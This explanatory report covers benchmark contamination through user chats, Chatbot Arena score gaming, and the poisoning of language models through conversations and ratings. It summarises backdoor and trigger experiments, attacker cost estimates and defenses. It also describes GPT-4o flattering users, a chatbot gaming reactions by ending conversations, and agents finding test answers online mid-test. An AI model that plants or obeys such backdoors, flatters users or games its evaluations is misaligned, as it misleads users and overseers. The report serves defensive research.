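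Icecuber has the largest gap in the ARC-AGI-1 results, but it won a competition in 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed, so users' conversations can't have caused the gap. ARC Prize says the public tasks in that version are easier, and a developer who can see the public tasks will naturally tune a system to them. These two causes could also explain the chatbots' smaller gaps.

GPT-4's failure on the newer Codeforces problems is unlikely to be chance, even with only ten problems from each period. But the older problems had been online longer, so the web is the obvious source of any leak.

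Another comparison from 2026 uses a separate private test instead of a private half of the same one. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, but it improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, yet did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same kind, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

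How testers run a model can also change its score far more than a leak does. In ARC Prize's tests on the same semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, at the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 98.6% with software that preserved the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, when the evaluation company Vals AI let another Claude model answer the questions Fable 5 refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the score fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

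None of these comparisons sets pasted questions against similar unpasted ones, as the chemist's split would, so none can implicate chats.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena uses its visitors' conversations as the test. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site then turns the votes into ratings. LMSYS-Chat-1M, the log in which researchers found so many benchmark questions, came from the same website.

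Companies receive some of these prompts because their models have to answer them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates that the two companies with the most access received 19.2% and 20.4% of Arena's data. Prompts can repeat, as some did in LMSYS-Chat-1M. If five visitors ask the same question and each has a 20.4% chance of reaching a given company, the company has a 68% chance of receiving it at least once. It can then train on the question before another visitor asks it.

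Reiter reports in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* that training on Arena data can double a model's score. The score is probably something like the share of comparisons a model wins. It can't be Arena's own rating, because those ratings run past 1,000 and companies boast about leads of 5 to 20 points. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a blog post about private testing, cites Google's Gemma models as an example of developers training on Arena chats to improve their ratings.

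Only part of such a gain is contamination, where the model has already seen a test question because it trained on a prompt that was repeated. The model may also have learned what kind of answer Arena's visitors like, which could help it with other users too.

Companies can also raise their ratings without any training, by testing many variants of a model and keeping only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one company tested 27 private variants before it released a single model, which took second place. If 27 equally good variants have ratings with a random error of 5 points, the highest-rated one will look about 10 points better than it is. The researchers confirmed on the live site that submitting identical copies of a model and keeping the best score raised the result.

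Arena's operators replied that submitting more models than a competitor isn't unfair, because every company is free to submit more. That answers the complaint about access to testing, but not the one about choosing which scores to publish. Arena also showed closed models to visitors more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, so the makers of closed models collected more data.

### Biases of private curators

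Private testing protects questions by giving one organization control over the whole process, but that organization may have interests of its own. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* points out that Scale has ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere, which were also its customers. A company that sells training data has a reason to make its customers' models look good. It could do so without falsifying anything, by writing questions that suit those models' strengths.

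Bias can arise even if everyone acts in good faith. If the same people write training answers for one model and later judge several models, they may prefer the one that has learned their style. In the post, researchers simulated this with two imaginary data companies. GPT-4o played the staff of one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the staff of the other. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two trained models' replies to 805 new prompts.

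GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred it only 39.1% of the time. The difference amounts to 44 points on an Arena-style rating. At least one judge therefore favored the model trained on its own answers, but the experiment can't show how much each did so, because nobody knows which model was better. People may also be less partial to their own style than chatbots are. The problem mostly affects tests that rely on someone judging an answer's quality, rather than tests like FrontierMath, where answers are either right or wrong.

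Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private while publishing what the test measures, how it is scored, and the evidence that the score is meaningful. The SAT works roughly this way. ARC Prize partly follows this approach. It accepts donations from AI companies but names the donors, gives them no special access to its hidden tasks, and has outside academics review its methods.

An auditor can also check a private test by sampling it. Rajore and colleagues calculate that if an auditor examines 100 randomly chosen questions and finds nothing wrong, the auditor can conclude that at least 95% of the test is sound, because a worse test would have at most a 0.6% chance of passing. To stop the owner from substituting better questions, the auditor can first demand a cryptographic commitment to every question, which fixes its content without revealing it. The owner then reveals only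 the questions the auditor picks. The method suits large tests best, since 100 questions would be half of the chemist's test.

### Answers found during the test

Han and colleagues call it search-time contamination when an agent finds a test's answers online while taking the test. They tested agents on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the dataset with answers on HuggingFace. When the researchers blocked HuggingFace, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole score is less than half a point, which could matter only in a close ranking. Further experiments suggested that other websites also supplied answers.

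A tester can prevent this kind of leak by turning off search. Blocking a few sites is less reliable, because the answers may be on others. Search can also expose private tests, since an agent may type part of a secret question into a search engine. ARC Prize keeps web search off for this reason.

Search-time contamination is much easier to detect than training-data contamination, because the evidence is in the agent's logs. In Han and colleagues' study, agents often mentioned in their reasoning that they had found the question and its answer on HuggingFace.

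## Poisoning a model through conversations and ratings

The chemist didn't intend to change the next model, but someone else could do so deliberately by filling conversations with material that teaches it to repeat a false claim, recommend insecure code or ignore its safety rules. Researchers call this data poisoning, which means placing content in training data in order to change how the trained model behaves. Many of their experiments plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally for anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

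Attackers could also poison a model through ratings. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, points out that they could give a chatbot's bad answers thumbs-ups and gradually shift its behavior without breaking into any of the company's systems. Users can also shift a model's behavior without meaning to, as ChatGPT's users did in 2025.

### Experiments with poisoned ratings

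Early work on this problem looked at paid annotators. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who was supposed to choose the safer of two replies but chose the more harmful one whenever the prompt contained a secret trigger. They trained a reward model on a mixture of honest and dishonest choices, then used it to train a chatbot through reinforcement learning.

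With 212 dishonest choices, about 0.5% of the data, the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer reply fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the backdoor reached the chatbot only when about 5% of the choices, more than 2,000, were dishonest. A share of 3% was enough if the chatbot trained on the data twice or the attacker focused on a single harmful topic.

This gap between the reward model and the chatbot fits Pappu and colleagues' finding that a reward model passes on very little of the text it was trained on. Rando and Tramèr thought poisoning 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They also warned that poisoned choices would be harder to filter out if developers automatically used feedback from chat products with millions of untrusted users.

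Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied that situation in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their simulated attacker was an ordinary user who could write prompts and rate replies, but could not write the replies or change the training data in any other way. The researchers mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary feedback and used direct preference training on open models with about 7 billion weights. The table shows how often the model chose or wrote the answer the attacker wanted.

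| Content | Type of question | Poisoned ratings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented creature | Two options | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | Two options | 200 of 2,000 | 34% | 80.7% |
| False financial news | Two options | 100, with 10,000 ordinary ones | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | Not reported | 60% |
| Invented creature or false news | Open-ended | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Not reported | No lasting change |
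| Invented creature or false news | Open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | Not reported | 16% |

The multiple-choice results suggest a smaller effect than they first appear to. A model guessing between two options would choose the false one half the time, so 65% means that the model went from rejecting the claim to mildly preferring it. When the researchers asked about the creature or the news without offering options, the model almost always gave its original answer, and even a training set that was half poison changed only 16% of the replies.

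The attack worked much better on code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact. If so, ratings are a bigger threat to a model's habits than to its knowledge. The attacks barely changed the model's score on a short test of general knowledge, so a company that checked only such scores would not notice them.

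Most of these experiments used a method that learns from single ratings. When the researchers switched to one that learns from pairs of replies, they reported that the model gave the false answer in only 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended ones. They describe the two methods as having comparable effects, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers.

The paper presents this as something a single user could do, but the simulation put all the poisoned ratings straight into the training set. A real user's ratings would first have to pass the company's selection and filtering, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't test the safeguards of commercial systems.

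### A fixed number or a fixed share

The difficulty of an attack depends greatly on whether the attacker needs a certain share of the training data or just a certain number of examples. If a company trains on a million rated replies, 5% would be 50,000, which would take a large campaign. One patient person could produce a hundred ratings, or 0.01% of the total.

The largest experiment on this question tested poisoned documents rather than ratings. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to make the model write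 gibberish after a trigger phrase.

Adding 250 documents poisoned models of every size tested, but adding 100 poisoned none of them. The largest model was trained on more clean text than the others, and this did not protect it, even though the 250 documents contained only about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training text.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an open model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The backdoor's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. Experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers, gave similar results.

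Hillel and colleagues suggest that dilution helps so little because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most clean examples are unrelated to the attacker's subject and so don't counteract them. For example, ten thousand ratings of recipes and cover letters wouldn't correct a false claim about the stock market. By the same reasoning, an obscure subject would be easier to poison than a popular one, because fewer honest users would rate answers about it.

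This may only appear to contradict the 5% threshold, because the older experiment couldn't really separate the share of poisoned choices from their number. Rando and Tramèr always used a dataset of the same size, so 5% always meant roughly 2,100 choices. They did find that two passes over data with 3% poison worked less well than one pass with 5%, and took this as a sign that the share matters more. But a second pass only repeats the same choices, which may not have the same effect as adding new ones.

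The training method could also explain part of the difference, since the poison had to pass through a reward model only in the earlier experiments. Nobody has published the same comparison for a reward model trained on millions of ratings, which would be closest to what a large chat company might use.

### Why 250 conversations are not 250 documents

If a company selected 250 hostile conversations for a post-training set of 23 million examples, they would make up about 0.001% of it, a larger share than the poisoned documents had in the largest model's training text. They would also come late in training, so less training would follow to weaken their effect. If the result for documents applied directly to conversations, the company would have reason to worry.

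The experimental result probably doesn't carry over directly to chats, mainly because the attacker in the experiments wrote both the trigger and the behavior that was supposed to follow it in each poisoned document. In a chat, the attacker writes only the prompt, and the new model isn't trained to produce that text if the company trains it only on replies. A pipeline like Meta's weakens the attack further by replacing the logged reply.

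The poisoned documents were also much longer than most prompts, averaging 1,680 tokens compared with about 70 for a prompt in LMSYS-Chat-1M. At that length, 250 ordinary prompts would contain only 4% as much text. An attacker could paste longer passages, but prompts that are unusually long and similar to each other are easier for a company to spot.

Making a model write gibberish is also a simple goal, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behavior would need more examples. They did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

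*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines hostile text that outsiders add to ordinary websites, such as those that let visitors contribute. To enter training data, the text has to be on the page when a crawler visits, remain after software extracts the main text, and pass the developer's filters. Any developer that crawls the page can pick it up. By contrast, a chat reaches one company, which may never select it for training, and the attacker cannot check whether it was selected.

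The next table shows how many chats an attacker would need, on average, to get 250 of them selected. It is based on the selection rates estimated earlier and assumes no filtering. The last column assumes 20 chats per account.

| Chance of selecting each chat | Chats needed | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 8.3 million | 417,000 |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | 12,500 |
| 0.04 | 6,250 | 313 |

At the lowest rate, the attacker would need about as many accounts as a small social network has users. Even so, 8.3 million prompts would be only about 0.001% of the eligible prompts ChatGPT receives in a year, too few for OpenAI to notice in its total traffic. It would have to detect the attack from similarities among the accounts.

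A company with little traffic might select chats at the highest rate. The attacker would also need fewer chats if the company favored rated ones. If it selected one in a hundred of those, about 25,000 rated chats would be enough.

Safety filters may be more exposed to poisoning than chatbots, because companies seek out new attacks to train the filters on. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that a few poisoned submissions can have an outsized effect when a company generates many variations of the attacks it collects and trains its filter on them.

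### Clean data can make poison stronger

Clean data may not dilute poison very much, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data made the poison work.

In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German. It then wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up traits from a copy of itself through data that seems unrelated to those traits. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other people without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on both sets answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

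More training doesn't explain this. Training on the poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%.

This is probably because the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. Each contains both a request for numbers and the name Michael, so the hidden trait could be linked to either. Training tends to link it to the request for numbers, which is the larger feature and takes less adjustment, so the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain requests for numbers without the trait, so only the name can explain when the trait appears.

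Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple statistical model. The share of the trait that appears in chats containing the trigger is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q is the similarity between the two kinds of task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to connect the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. The researchers set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration.

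With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 76%. With only 100 poisoned examples and the same clean data, L is 6%, because c/n_p stays large however much clean data there is. In the experiment, the model needed about 500 poisoned examples. The formula is only a rough guide, and it can't explain why another model learned the trait from a very large amount of poison alone.

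The effect does not depend on one model copying another. When the researchers trained a model on 600 outdated bird names from an 1838 book, at most 10% of its replies to prompts with the trigger sounded like those of a nineteenth-century person. Adding 20,000 modern bird names raised this to 71.9%. In another experiment, they trained a model on answers written to cheat the grading, each paired with an instruction to cheat. When given that instruction, the model produced harmful or otherwise misaligned replies to 6.7% of unrelated questions. This rose to 15.7% when ordinary answers made up most of the training set.

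A company's chat logs could easily provide the clean half of such a mixture. If an attacker poisoned chats about a common task, thousands of honest users would supply examples of the same task without the trigger. Unrelated chats would help the attacker less. The model produced no German when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, although some of the effect remained when only half of the lists were replaced.

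These experiments used small models, and nearly all the language experiments trained adapters instead of the full weights. The researchers also chose the replies in the training data, which a chat user can't do. The result is more useful as a warning about how companies check data. If an engineer fine-tunes a test model on a suspicious batch of chats and sees no effect, the batch may still have an effect once it is part of the full training set.

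### What has happened in released products

Recent research papers do not appear to document anyone poisoning a commercial model through its chats. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a company that caught an attack might not disclose it, and a working backdoor could go unnoticed as long as nobody else typed the trigger.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016, is an obvious but doubtful historical example of poisoning through conversations. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because it had posted a series of offensive tweets, and blamed trolls for exploiting the way Tay based its replies on its interactions with people. But users could also tell Tay to repeat whatever they said, and according to Neowin, some of the hateful tweets were repetitions of this kind. Tay did not have to learn anything from users to produce those tweets. Tay's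 users could also see the results within hours, whereas someone who types hostile text into a chat product today may wait months for a model that has trained on it.

The clearest case of users' ratings changing a commercial model involved no attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. The model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

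OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already combined several reward signals during reinforcement learning, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the new signal favored agreeable replies. Together with other changes, it weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

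The ratings were therefore one of several causes. OpenAI had also changed how it used memory and newer data, and its early assessment was that each change looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have caused the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial had the same weakness as the training. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

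Training on user ratings can also have odd side effects that nobody wanted, even when every rating is honest. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn more "love" reactions from its users. Users tended to give these reactions at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes answered "Bye!" turn after turn. That version also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

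### How well the defenses work

Random sampling is the easiest protection, and most large companies already have it without deliberate effort. It can force an attacker to submit thousands of chats for each one that reaches training. It doesn't filter out a preference that most users share, because a random sample of ratings contains the same preference as the full set.

Removing duplicates catches the crudest attacks, in which someone submits the same text repeatedly. Comparing texts by meaning also catches lightly reworded copies, but it removes some legitimate conversations too. A company has no similar reason to discard a hundred thumbs-up ratings on a hundred different replies.

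Limiting the number of rated chats accepted from each account deals more directly with the single user whom Hillel and colleagues considered. If a company accepted at most five per account, an attacker who needed 100 poisoned ratings would need at least 20 accounts. If the company then selected one in a thousand of those chats, the attacker would need about 20,000 accounts. The company has to apply the limit before it removes account information from the chats to protect users' privacy, because afterwards it can't tell which chats came from the same account.

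Review is less dependable. People can read only a tiny fraction of the chats, and an individual poisoned example may look harmless. Automated screening covers much more, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmful training data can get through it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that reveal where data came from, such as distinctive templates, before mixing it with other data. They haven't tested this, and it wouldn't remove a trigger hidden in ordinary prose.

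A separate check on rewards would help most against the kind of problem OpenAI had. Suppose one reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for users' approval, while a more flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the company adds the scores, the flattering reply wins by 1.4 to 1.2. If it first rejects every reply with a quality score below 0.8, the better reply wins. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* proposes a rule of this sort for the chatbot that kept saying goodbye, with a helpfulness score as the condition. The model that scores quality should not learn from the same users' ratings, because Rando and Tramèr needed only 212 dishonest choices to corrupt a reward model.

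Testing before release works well for detecting changes that affect everyone, if someone thinks to test for them. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for stopping a release. It also considered an extra trial phase for users who volunteer. These measures probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because testers would have to guess the trigger.

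Companies can also undo a bad update if they notice it. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within two days of the release and then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. But a company that discovered a backdoor a year later might already have trained several newer models on the same chats.

### An attacker and an accidental leak

The chemist's question can leak after a single paste, with no further effort and no second account, though a leak is unlikely if the company selects one chat in a thousand. At that rate, an attacker who submitted a thousand chats could expect the company to select about one, whereas the attack using documents worked with 250.

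Duplicate removal, account limits and safety review are better suited to stopping an attacker than to catching a test question from a genuine customer. The customer's question appears once and contains nothing harmful, so all three defenses would let it through. An attacker has to submit many examples that push the model in one direction, and the company can look for that pattern.

However, an attacker with money and patience could submit chats for years, try the trigger on every new model and adjust the campaign. The chemist's leak, by contrast, happens once and might change a few answers on one test. A government could afford 12,500 accounts, but it might still prefer to put its text on the web, where it would control whole documents and could reach several developers at once.

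Honest users can also push a model toward the same error without coordinating. If a popular textbook gave the wrong product for a chemical reaction, thousands of students might give the chatbot a thumbs-down each time it contradicted the book. Account limits and duplicate removal would not catch these ratings, because the accounts would be real, the wording would vary, and each student would have rated only a few replies. The next model could then learn the textbook's mistake.
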